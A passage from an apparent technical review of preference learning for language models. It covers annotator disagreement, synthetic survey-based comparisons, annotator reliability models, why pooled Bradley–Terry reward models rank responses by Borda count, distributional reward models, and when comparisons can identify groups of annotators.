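All of the Community Alignment annotators needed some English, even in Brazil and Italy, because the instructions were in English. In the US sample, 77% had finished a degree or other post-secondary course. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches their countries' populations on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education and warn against treating the subset as fully representative. PRISM's participants were also paid online workers, and they were disproportionately white, Western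 and educated.

Both datasets contain few comparisons per person. *EXACT* (2026) describes PRISM as "inherently sparse", with about 20 comparisons per person on average and only about 10 for some. If a person picks the warmer of two responses 60% of the time, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from about 38% to 82% after 19 independent choices, and from 48% to 72% after 67. Both intervals include 50%, which would mean no preference. Personalised reward models therefore have to use data from other annotators, and developers with a fixed budget have to choose between recruiting more people and asking each person for more comparisons.

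*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that 20 or so comparisons from each person may add little to pooled data. The study brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years for blind conversations with several models. They preferred a model trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM data to a generic one, but a version that had also learned from each participant's own ratings did only marginally better than the pooled model. One possible reason is that each person provided so little data. Another is that the pooled model can learn which responses suit which kinds of prompt, and a PRISM prompt already reflects something about the person who wrote it.

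### Writing comparisons from survey answers

Human comparisons are expensive, so *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) generates comparisons from an existing survey, the Integrated Values Survey. The survey has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly from face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples, so it includes many people who would never sign up for online annotation work. The first release of PLURAL covers 100 respondents in each of 20 countries and has about 500,000 comparisons.

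A language model receives one respondent's demographic profile and their answers to a group of related questions, such as how important family, work and leisure are to them. It writes a realistic prompt, a response that fits the answers and a plausible response that conflicts with them. A further step expands both responses into chatbot style. The model does this five times for each of 41 question groups, always in English.

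The generated responses keep much of the information about country in the survey answers. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated responses, against 20% by chance. Agarwal and colleagues also trained Llama models on data from individual countries. Evaluators in India judged 62% of the time that the PLURAL-trained model's response was more typical of their country's values than the response of a model trained on Community Alignment. In Brazil they did so 52% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The adapted models kept only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles.

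PLURAL's respondents never saw or chose between the two responses, so the "preferred" one is a language model's prediction of how an opinion on family or work would carry over to a chatbot's advice. The five comparisons from one question group all rest on the same few survey answers, so the total of 500,000 overstates the evidence. The data also cannot show whether a respondent would have rejected the response matching their values because it was preachy or too long.

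Some evidence suggests that such guesses are unreliable for individuals. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each returning participant using that person's profile. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. Zhang and colleagues' survey gives a separate reason to doubt guesses based on national values, since people's preferences over everyday chatbot responses varied a great deal within each country and very little between countries.

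## The Diverging Preferences study of why annotators disagree

Community Alignment shows how often people disagree about the same responses, but not why. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhang from Community Alignment's lead author) looks for the reasons in two other datasets. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately on several criteria. The researchers used only the overall helpfulness score, from 1 to 5, and counted a one-point gap between two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

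The study classed a pair's preferences as diverging if annotators chose different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Like agreement rates, these figures could result from random error alone. Four annotators with identical preferences who each erred 12% of the time would disagree on 40% of pairs.

### What the annotators disagreed about

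The researchers therefore read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes for each pair was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6. The percentages overlap because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
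|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt |
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings for comparing two hot pots |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
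| Complexity | 10% | 10% | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question |
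| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Two wrong algorithms for the same mathematical problem |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, with over 75% of cases influenced by things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The table supports a weaker claim, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. If one response is seven times as long as the other, a reader will naturally attribute the disagreement to length, even if one annotator clicked the wrong button. The list of causes has no category for such slips, since "errors" refers to mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive. The study identifies features of the prompts and responses that could have caused disagreement, but researchers would need to ask annotators the same questions again to learn how much of it was stable.

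### What a majority label discards

Developers often reduce several annotators' choices to a single majority label. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the population's preference as the average of p_h(x) over all annotators, where p_h(x) is the probability that annotator h prefers response B in pair x. A majority label records only whether that average appears to be above or below 50%, so a 4–0 vote and a 3–1 vote get the same label.

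Hiring more annotators makes the distortion worse. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of five picks A 68% of the time, but a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time. A reward model trained on the 101-annotator labels would learn to predict A with near certainty, even though 40% of people don't prefer it. With an even number of annotators, the label may also depend on how the developer breaks ties. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts on a MultiPref pair disagree 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule decides the expert label for about half the dataset.

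To test the effect on reward models, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B, some on majority labels and others on every annotator's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its own preferred response in held-out pairs:

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
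|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Agreed tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the models were as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. Training on all labels made them less confident about both, but still didn't separate the two. A confidence of 66% is reasonable for a contested pair, since a 3–1 vote gives 75% and a 2–2 vote gives 50%. The larger mistake is giving only 67% to pairs on which nobody opposed the majority. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly more confident about agreed pairs than contested ones.

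A judge based on a language model had the same problem on MultiPref, declaring a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones. This behaviour could penalise a developer whose model handles divisive requests with a consistent policy, such as asking what the user meant.

### Predicting the spread as well as the average

The proposed solution is a reward model that outputs two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It treats an annotator's reward for A as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and likewise for B. The difference between the two rewards then has

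mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for annotators judging similar responses alike. During training, the researchers set ρ from the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 as a significant one, with the same cut-offs in reverse for B. Training adjusts the numbers so that the predicted share of each answer matches the annotators' actual answers.

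Suppose A and B have equal means. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts a tie 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts a tie only 20% of the time and a significant preference 45% of the time, split equally between A and B. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give 50% in both cases. However, the spread doesn't show which annotators prefer A. (An earlier method, distributional preference learning, also predicts a spread, but from plain choices.)

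Zhang and colleagues looked for contested pairs by checking for a small difference in means relative to the spreads. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref pairwise accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 pairwise accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
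|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new models detect disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy, but their AUROC of about 0.6 is modest. They are more useful for finding extreme cases. Diverging Preferences used the last model in the table to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred compliance.

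### Treating disagreement as unreliability

An older tradition assumes that there is one correct ranking and that annotators differ in how well they report it. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this into the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator k a reliability η_k between 0 and 1:

P(k chooses A over B) = η_k σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_k) σ(r(B) − r(A))

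An annotator with η = 1 follows the shared reward, and one with η = 0 follows its reverse. At η = 0.5, an annotator chooses each option with 50% probability whatever the rewards are, so their choices don't affect the learned rewards.

The method estimates rewards and reliabilities in turn. Suppose 100 annotators judge which of two texts is harder to read. Eighty pick the harder text 90% of the time, while the other twenty misread the instructions and pick it 10% of the time.

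1. Crowd-BT starts by assuming that everyone has η = 1. The harder text wins 74% of all choices, so its score is 1.05 points higher.
2. Holding the scores fixed, the method finds the η that best explains each person's choices. This is 1 for the eighty and 0 for the twenty.
3. It then refits the scores with these reliabilities. Since it now reads the twenty's choices backwards, the lead grows to 2.2 points, which corresponds to 90%.

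Chen and colleagues tested this on 12,728 real comparisons of reading difficulty by 624 people. The documents had known grade levels, so the researchers could check the answers. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 66.9% for taking majority votes first.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a different formula:

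P(k chooses A over B) = σ(c_k (r(A) − r(B)))

Here c_k is the annotator's competence, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (random) to 1. The two formulas differ on easy questions. In Crowd-BT, an annotator with η = 0.75 picks the better response at most 75% of the time, however obvious the choice is. With c_k = 0.5, an annotator is right 62% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 88% when it is 4, which seems more realistic for someone who is honest but imprecise.

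Their algorithm, BoRaEM, also alternates between people and rewards. For each comparison, let d be the current reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The algorithm computes a weight w = tanh(c_k d/2) / (2c_k d), or 1/4 if c_k d is zero, and updates the annotator's competence to

c_k = Σd / (2 Σwd²)

with both sums over that person's comparisons. Suppose someone makes ten comparisons with a gap of 1 point and picks the higher-scoring response in seven. Then Σd = 7 − 3 = 4. Starting from c = 0.8, each weight is 0.2375, so the new competence is 4 / 4.75 = 0.84. Five out of ten would give 0, and three out of ten would give −0.84. (The full algorithm also pulls these values slightly towards zero.) With the competences and weights fixed, the best rewards follow from a set of linear equations. Repeating the steps never makes the fit worse, though it may settle on a solution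 that is not the best overall.

On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, BoRaEM ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for plain Bradley–Terry. On the reading data it reached 69.6%, slightly below Crowd-BT's 70.0% in the same test. The gains on real data are small, perhaps partly because the creators of the face dataset had already removed annotators who failed test questions. BoRaEM ran about twenty times faster than Crowd-BT on the faces. It was also much more robust than plain Bradley–Terry when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, who made up as much as 44% of the annotators. However, plain Bradley–Terry did better in simulations with no hostile annotators and few comparisons, because it has fewer parameters to estimate.

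Sparse data can also make honest annotators look unreliable. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), most annotators had estimated reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, and most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few examples.

### A minority that looks like sabotage

Now suppose the 100 annotators are comparing chatbot replies. Eighty choose the warmer reply 90% of the time, and twenty, who prefer brisk replies, choose the brisker one 90% of the time. The numbers are the same as in the reading example, so Crowd-BT again gives the twenty a reliability of 0 and counts their choices of the brisk reply as votes for the warm one. The warm reply's lead rises from 1.05 points in the pooled model to 2.2, so the correction serves the minority worse than pooling did.

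More comparisons of this kind would not help, because the formula gives the same probabilities for a person who has the opposite rewards and follows them as for one who shares the majority's rewards but answers against them. Reversing every reward and every competence at once also leaves BoRaEM's predictions unchanged, so its starting assumption that people are mostly competent decides which side counts as right. Chen and colleagues simulated a crowd with an average reliability of one third. Starting from η = 1, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly. Checking each person first on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90%.

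A real minority would probably disagree with the majority only about some things. Suppose the twenty share the majority's preference for accuracy, which decides half the pairs, and reverse its preference for warmth, which decides the rest. They then agree with the majority's ranking half the time, so Crowd-BT gives them a reliability of 0.5 and their labels no weight, although each has clear and stable preferences.

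Separating these cases takes other evidence:

- **Repeated questions** identify people who answer at random, since they match their own earlier answers only half the time. The order of the responses should change between repeats, or a person who always picks the left one will look perfectly consistent. However, a perverse annotator can be just as consistent as a sincere one.
- **Agreed test items** identify perverse answers. People who like brisk replies should still prefer a correct sum to a wrong one, while someone who reverses everything will not. These items must not depend on taste. Chen and colleagues suggest that, without experts, researchers could use pairs that more than ten people have judged with at least 90% agreement. A 5% minority could fail such a test simply by having unusual preferences.
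- **Consistency across prompts** shows whether the disagreement has a pattern, like annotator 017's preference for warmer responses.

Written reasons can help too, although Xu and colleagues note that these reasons do not fully resolve whether a disagreement is an error. Researchers should also be wary of dividing annotators into good and bad. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compared how much people's ratings of harm varied within a theme with how much random answers would vary. Most people were more consistent than chance, but the scores formed a continuous range with no natural cut-off.

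### Correcting for different rating scales

People can also appear to disagree because they use rating scales differently. Among the art experts Zhao and colleagues studied, average scores on the five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. In HelpSteer2, such habits could determine whether a preference counts as slight or significant.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), corrects for this after training a pooled reward model. The method assumes that person j's rating of response x is

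rating = a_j r(x) + b_j + random error

where r(x) is the pooled model's score, the slope a_j shows how far the person spreads their ratings, and the offset b_j shows how generous they are. Fitting these separately for each person works badly with only a few ratings, so PEBS pulls each estimate towards the average:

adjusted estimate = ω_j × (person's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (average estimate)

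ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people, and V_j is the variance due to chance in person j's estimate. Suppose offsets average 60 on a 100-point scale with τ² = 100, and person j's estimate is 80. If four ratings give V_j = 100, then ω_j = 0.5 and the adjusted offset is 70. With 36 ratings, V_j falls to about 11 and the adjusted offset rises to 78.

On 1,394 PRISM participants, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a rating by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Separate fits without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. PEBS beat the pooled fit once a person had given five ratings, while separate fits needed twenty to match the pooled fit. PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of people, and Raj recommends checking whether minorities are the ones affected. It moves the estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, even if those people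 really are unusual. The method also failed badly in some tests on other base models. With Llama-3-8B, the error in predicting HelpSteer2 coherence scores rose by 171%.

PEBS left pairwise accuracy at exactly 68.3%. A person's offset adds the same amount to the scores of both responses, so it cancels out when the two are compared. A positive slope changes the size of the gap between the scores but not which one is higher. Adjusting offsets alone accounted for 7.5 of the 8.6 percentage points of improvement, so most of the benefit is irrelevant to comparison data.

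A negative slope would mean that someone tends to dislike what the pooled model scores highly, as the twenty annotators above do. Only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope after shrinkage. But shrinkage pulls negative slopes towards the positive average, so this is not a reliable count of people with opposite tastes.

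## Hidden context and what a pooled reward model learns

When a pooled reward model scores only two responses, the one that wins more comparisons ranks first. With three or more, the model may rank a response first even though most annotators prefer a different one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which ranking the model learns.

### Information the reward model never receives

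"Distributional Preference Learning" defines hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for them, while the other customers would rather read something else. Income affects which response customers prefer, but the reward model receives only prompts and responses, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

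In pooled data, the annotator's identity is hidden context. The instructions are too, if a developer merges comparisons made under different ones. A random slip also counts, because it can be treated as a momentary influence that nobody recorded, so the definition covers both random error and heterogeneous preferences.

Let u(a, z) be the utility of response a in context z, meaning how much it is worth to that annotator at that moment. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that annotators always choose the response with the higher utility, and toss a coin if the two are equal. Ignoring ties, the share of comparisons that a wins against b is

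p(a, b) = probability over contexts z that u(a, z) > u(b, z)

However many comparisons a developer collects, a pooled model can learn only these shares.

### Why the ranking follows Borda count

The main theorem is that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others:

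Borda(a) = average of p(a, b) over all other responses b

The reason lies in how the fit settles. Raising r(a) slightly changes the loss on the pair a and b in proportion to σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), the predicted win rate minus the actual one. When the loss is at its minimum, these differences cancel out for each response, so

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

with both sums over the other responses. The fit therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

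Adding ½ to both sides, as though each response had also tied with itself, turns the left side into f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)), summed over all responses b. Because f is the same for every response and increases with t, a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this short proof and traces the underlying equation back to Zermelo.

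The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly, and a reward function that can give each response any score. Real reward models violate the last assumption because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Borda count is therefore best read as what an ideal pooled model would learn.

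### A majority that loses

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, and the other 45% rank them b, c, a. These are the shares and the predictions of the best-fitting pooled model:

| Pair | Annotators who choose the first response | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 55% | 37% |
| a against c | 55% | 73% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

Response a has a Borda count of 0.55 and b has (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, so b ranks first, although most people prefer a to b. The fitted reward for b is 0.53 higher than for a. The two predicted win rates for a are each off by 18 percentage points, in opposite directions, and they average exactly 55%.

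This result is easy to defend because nobody ranks b last, while 45% of annotators rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority. Critics usually complain that it favours bland responses, and it can also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

If the developer had first reduced each pair to a majority label, which amounts to Copeland's method, response a would have ranked first because most annotators prefer it in both of its pairs. Using majority labels instead of everyone's labels therefore affects which response wins as well as how confident the model is.

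In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use summaries of different lengths to illustrate the complaint about blandness. A third of annotators value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse values, and the rest value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have a higher average utility than medium ones (1.33 against 1), but the pooled model ranks medium first. The size of the effect depends on how consistently people choose. If they follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as Shirali and colleagues assume, medium is only slightly preferred, winning 50.3% of its comparisons while long and short each win 49.8%. If everyone always picks the summary they value more, medium wins 67% and the others 42% each.

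### A strong preference that counts for little

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response a to response b by 1 point of utility, and the other 40% prefer b by 10. On average, b is worth 3.4 points more (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1). But if people always choose the response they prefer, a wins 60% of comparisons, and the pooled model scores it 0.405 points higher than b.

Training can turn this small lead into a large one. Under the formula behind DPO, training multiplies the odds of giving response a rather than response b by exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, so a language model that initially gave the two responses equally often would end up giving response a 98% of the time.

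The example depends on people choosing without error. If they followed the Bradley–Terry formula instead, the majority would pick a only 73% of the time and the minority almost never, so a would win 44% of comparisons and b would rank first. People make fewer mistakes when their preference is stronger, so mistakes carry some information about preference strength, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the majority preferred a by 2 points, a would win 53% of comparisons and rank first again, even though b would still have the higher average by 2.8 points.

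No algorithm can reliably recover people's average values from their pooled choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In the first, half the people value b 3 points more than a, and half value it 1 point less. In the second, half value b 1 point more than a, and half value it 3 points less. Both populations split 50–50 between a and b, but b has the higher average in the first and the lower average in the second.

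It is debatable whether the average is the right target. Borda count limits how much any one person's strong feelings can affect the result, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the Pell Grant case, it seems clearly wrong to ignore how much the information matters to the minority. But if the strong preference were for flattery instead, many developers would be glad to give it less weight.

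Under a mild condition on the noise, pooling preserves the order of average utilities if hidden context only adds independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. Ordinary mistakes of this kind therefore don't distort the ranking. The pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility when people disagree more about some responses than others.

### Which responses get compared

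So far we have assumed that each pair appears equally often. In real data, a language model generates the candidates and produces some kinds of response far more often than others. Borda count then becomes a weighted average, in which a response's score depends mostly on how often it beats the common alternatives. Shirali and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO.

Suppose again that annotators rank the responses either a, b, c or b, c, a. Each response in a pair is drawn independently, and a and b are equally common. The pooled reward model ranks a first if c makes up less than 10% of the draws, and b first if c makes up more, because b always beats c while a beats c only 55% of the time. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same mix would not help. In a numerical example by Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share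 from 2% to 4% changes the winner.

They found the same sensitivity in estimates from a real survey, in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the four possible answers were sampled equally, Borda count ranked the third first, although the fourth had the highest estimated average utility. A moderate change in the sampling changed which answer Borda count ranked first.

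Paraphrases can also change the result, since ten versions of c count as ten opponents. In a synthetic test, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) found that adding near-copies of responses significantly changed the rewards for answers about art and romance. Giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours kept the rewards stable, but this requires deciding which responses count as close.

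Even the weighted version may fail when some pairs appear more often than independent draws would produce. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that its proof of the theorem needs equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that the fit comes as close as it can to the true choice shares, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. To understand what a pooled model has learned, a developer therefore needs to know how the candidate responses were chosen, as well as who the annotators were.

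### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning and build two versions of it. In both, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. The range should show how the score varies with the hidden context.

The mean-and-variance version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, as in the later model by Zhang and colleagues. If an annotator chooses a over b, the loss is

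loss = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If μ_a is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that a wins 76% of the time. If both are 3, it predicts 59%.

The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Its loss is

loss = −log Σ Σ q_a(i) q_b(j) w(i, j)

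where q_a(i) is the probability that a has score i, and w(i, j) is 1 if i is higher than j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can put half the probability near 0 and half near 1, which suits a response that people either love or hate. A normal distribution has only one peak.

To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, they use a version of the explained-variance statistic from regression:

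r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

If the mean scores have a variance of 4 across responses, and the predicted distributions have an average variance of 1, then r² = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A lower r² means that more of the variation comes from something the model does not receive.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

For a test on real data, they used HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected as two separate sets of comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the collection in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers either sought help from a model and chose the more helpful and honest response, or provoked it and chose the more harmful one. Developers reverse the harmfulness choices before training. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from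 Human Feedback* (2024) reports 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

The two objectives often conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Once a developer merges the sets, the objective behind each choice is in principle hidden context, but in practice a model can infer it from the prompt. For example, a request for a bank-robbery plan almost certainly comes from the harmlessness set. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on the mixture could learn when each objective applied.

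Siththaranjan and colleagues ran into the same thing, so they made the context harder to infer. They picked half the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel them under the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotator, it agreed with that person 63% of the time. The researchers then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B on each objective separately and on both together:

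| Labels used for training | r², mean and variance | r², categorical | Helpfulness accuracy of an ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 68.2% |

Helpfulness accuracy is pairwise accuracy on the held-out helpfulness comparisons. In both versions, r² fell when the objectives were mixed, even though the model received no label for the objective. The two r² columns are not comparable, partly because the categorical version's training includes a small bonus for spreading out its predictions.

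The experiment shows that the method can detect a large conflict that researchers built into the data, but not that it can detect differences between people. Each single-objective set still pooled many annotators, and Bai and colleagues had mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

The spread also allows more cautious scoring, which ranks responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted distributions instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is μ − 2.33s, so a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 scores −0.33 and ranks below one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which scores 0.34. Cautious scoring made the reward model favour harmful compliance less often. Helpfulness accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.4% in the mean-and-variance version and stayed at 66.2% in the categorical one.

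Caution makes sense when being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. But if the hidden context is the annotator's identity, the same rule penalizes any response that people disagree about, including one that a minority badly wants, so the Pell Grant advice could lose again.

### What a wide spread means

Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread to represent hidden context rather than the model's uncertainty from limited data. With unlimited data, that uncertainty would disappear and the effect of hidden context would remain. With real data, the training loss does not separate the two. Lower confidence reduces the loss whenever the model predicts choices badly, whether the cause is disagreement between people, careless answers, or too few examples of that kind of response.

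Pairwise choices also don't determine the size of the spread. A gap of 1 point with standard deviations of 2.8 predicts that a wins 60% of the time, and so does a gap of 0.1 with standard deviations of 0.28. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. This scaling doesn't change r² either. When they trained such a model on HelpSteer2, its means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that the spread partly repeated information about quality.

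Another weakness is that the method treats the scores of two responses as independent. Suppose two long replies are almost identical, and each annotator either loves both or hates both. If one reply is slightly better, everyone may choose it. A model with wide, independent score distributions would predict a nearly even split, so training on that pair pushes the distributions to narrow, even though both replies are divisive.

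Zhang and colleagues trained the original mean-and-variance method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have several annotators per pair, so they could directly test how well it found contested pairs. Its AUROC was 0.549 and 0.573, slightly better than guessing. Its pairwise accuracy was 53.3% and 57.4%, more than ten points below a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's labels. The method did not show this loss of accuracy on HH-RLHF, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Their own model, which allows for correlated scores, had higher AUROC and pairwise accuracy.

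More flexible models may track disagreement better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its predicted distributions more often have several peaks on examples where human annotators disagree more. Real differences in preference would be expected to produce this pattern, although careless answers could also produce some of it.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels for each response, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the low one only 69% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The labels improved accuracy in most of their tests. However, the labels came from another reward model or an AI judge, so a spread fitted to them may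 be a poor measure of how much people differ.

A wide spread is therefore a reason to examine a response more closely, but it isn't proof that people disagree about it. Asking the same annotators again would give better evidence, and their IDs may then help show whether the people on each side form a group.

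## When comparisons can and cannot reveal groups of annotators

Even with unlimited comparisons, a developer can learn what groups of annotators produced them only if those groups are identifiable. A feature of a population is identifiable if populations that differ in it always produce different data. If two different populations would produce exactly the same comparisons, no algorithm can tell which one produced them.

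Imagine two populations that each consist of two equal groups. Every person makes one choice and never returns.

| | Half rank A > B > C, half C > B > A | Half rank B > A > C, half C > A > B |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 50% | 50% |
| A chosen over C | 50% | 50% |
| B chosen over C | 50% | 50% |
| A chosen as best of three | 50% | 0% |
| B chosen as best of three | 0% | 50% |
| C chosen as best of three | 50% | 50% |

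The two populations produce identical pairwise results, although everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. One three-way choice per person would distinguish them, as would two pairwise choices from the same person. In the first population, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, while in the second, nobody who picks A over B does. An annotator ID that links the two choices is therefore enough here.

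*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the related question of when pairwise data can separate lasting differences between people from the effect of forcing them to choose.

### Why a third response helps

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a more general version of this result in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style. The weights β differ between people, and the goal is to learn how they are distributed. If half the people have weights β and the other half have −β, people split 50–50 on every pair under the Bradley–Terry model, whatever β is, as in the earlier 90/10 example. One comparison per person therefore does not identify the distribution of weights.

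The cause is the symmetry of the logistic function. For small x,

σ(x) = 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + …

Apart from the constant, the series contains only odd powers of x. With one feature, the share of people choosing a response therefore depends on the averages of β, β³ and so on, but not on the average of β², which measures how far the weights spread from zero. With three responses, an indifferent person picks each with probability 1/3. The curve is not symmetric around that point, so even powers appear too.

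The positive result comes from a 2012 theorem in econometrics by Fox and colleagues. One best-of-three choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, without assuming a number of groups, if:

- the weights have finite moments that do not grow too fast (the Carleman condition), which holds for normal and uniform distributions, among others
- the features of every response vary freely in all directions around zero
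- the prompts and responses that people see are independent of their weights
- each choice is among at least three responses

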